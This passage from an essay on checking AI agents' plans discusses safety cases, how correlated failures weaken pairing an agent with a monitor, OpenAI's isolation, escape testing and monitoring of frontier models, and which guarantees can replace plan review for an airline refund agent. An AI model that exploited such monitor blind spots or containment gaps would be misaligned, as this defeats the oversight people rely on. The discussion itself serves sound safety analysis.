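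Dalrymple and colleagues describe this way of combining failure rates and also assume that the failures are independent. That assumption is often the weakest part of the argument. If the reservation record is wrong, the agent and the monitor will both approve the refund, and the combined rate for that kind of error could be as high as one in 1,000. In the Claude incidents, the prompt and the testers' expectations depended on the same mistaken belief about the network, so neither could make up for the other.

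OpenAI published guidelines on September 29, 2026, for training its most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training, not deployment, so they contain no argument that a released agent will handle customers' money correctly.

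In a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It says that in the research phase it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment.

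OpenAI relies more on alignment after release, when it can no longer isolate the model, but it also monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. This monitoring suggests that the company is not confident its agents will behave in every run, since a developer who had verified that would have little reason to keep watching them.

### Which guarantees replace a plan review

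Some guarantees about an agent do make part of a plan review unnecessary. For RES123, they work out as follows:

| What developers have established | What the reviewer can stop checking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no tool that changes records, moves money or sends private data out | side effects and leaks | whether the agent's answer is right |
| Software rejects any refund above the ticket price | the size of each refund | whether the customer is owed one, and whether the plan pays it twice |
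| Software allows a cancellation only if the flown check has just returned true | whether the plan makes that check | the grounds for cancelling, the order of the calls and what happens if the refund fails |
| The agent passed 1,000 realistic tests without a failure | nothing in particular | everything, if this case is unusual or the stakes are high |

The guarantees in the first three rows hold in every run, including this one, but a test result is only an average. An average can justify skipping reviews when mistakes are cheap and the airline cares about its total loss. Suppose a wrongful cancellation costs $400 on average and happens in 0.3% of 10,000 cases. The total loss is $12,000, while paying someone $3 to check each plan would cost $30,000. The airline would be better off without the checks even if they caught every mistake. For a single transfer of $5 million, the same failure rate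 means an expected loss of $15,000, which would pay for many hours of review.

Guaranteed Safe AI might not remove the need to check plans either. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to examine the system's output instead of the system itself, so even a model nobody understands could be safe to use. If the output is a plan for RES123, the verifier checks the plan before it runs, much as Soteria does. The guarantee about the agent then consists of software checking every plan it produces.

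A proof about the agent alone would have to cover both what the rules permit and what each user wants. When a user asked Claude Code to cancel "my job", a guarantee that it deletes only what its user asks it to delete would have been useless without a way to tell which job the user meant. Many requests also have several answers that the rules allow. If the airline agent can move a customer to either the 7 a.m. or the 9 p.m. flight, no proof completed before release can determine which one this customer would prefer.
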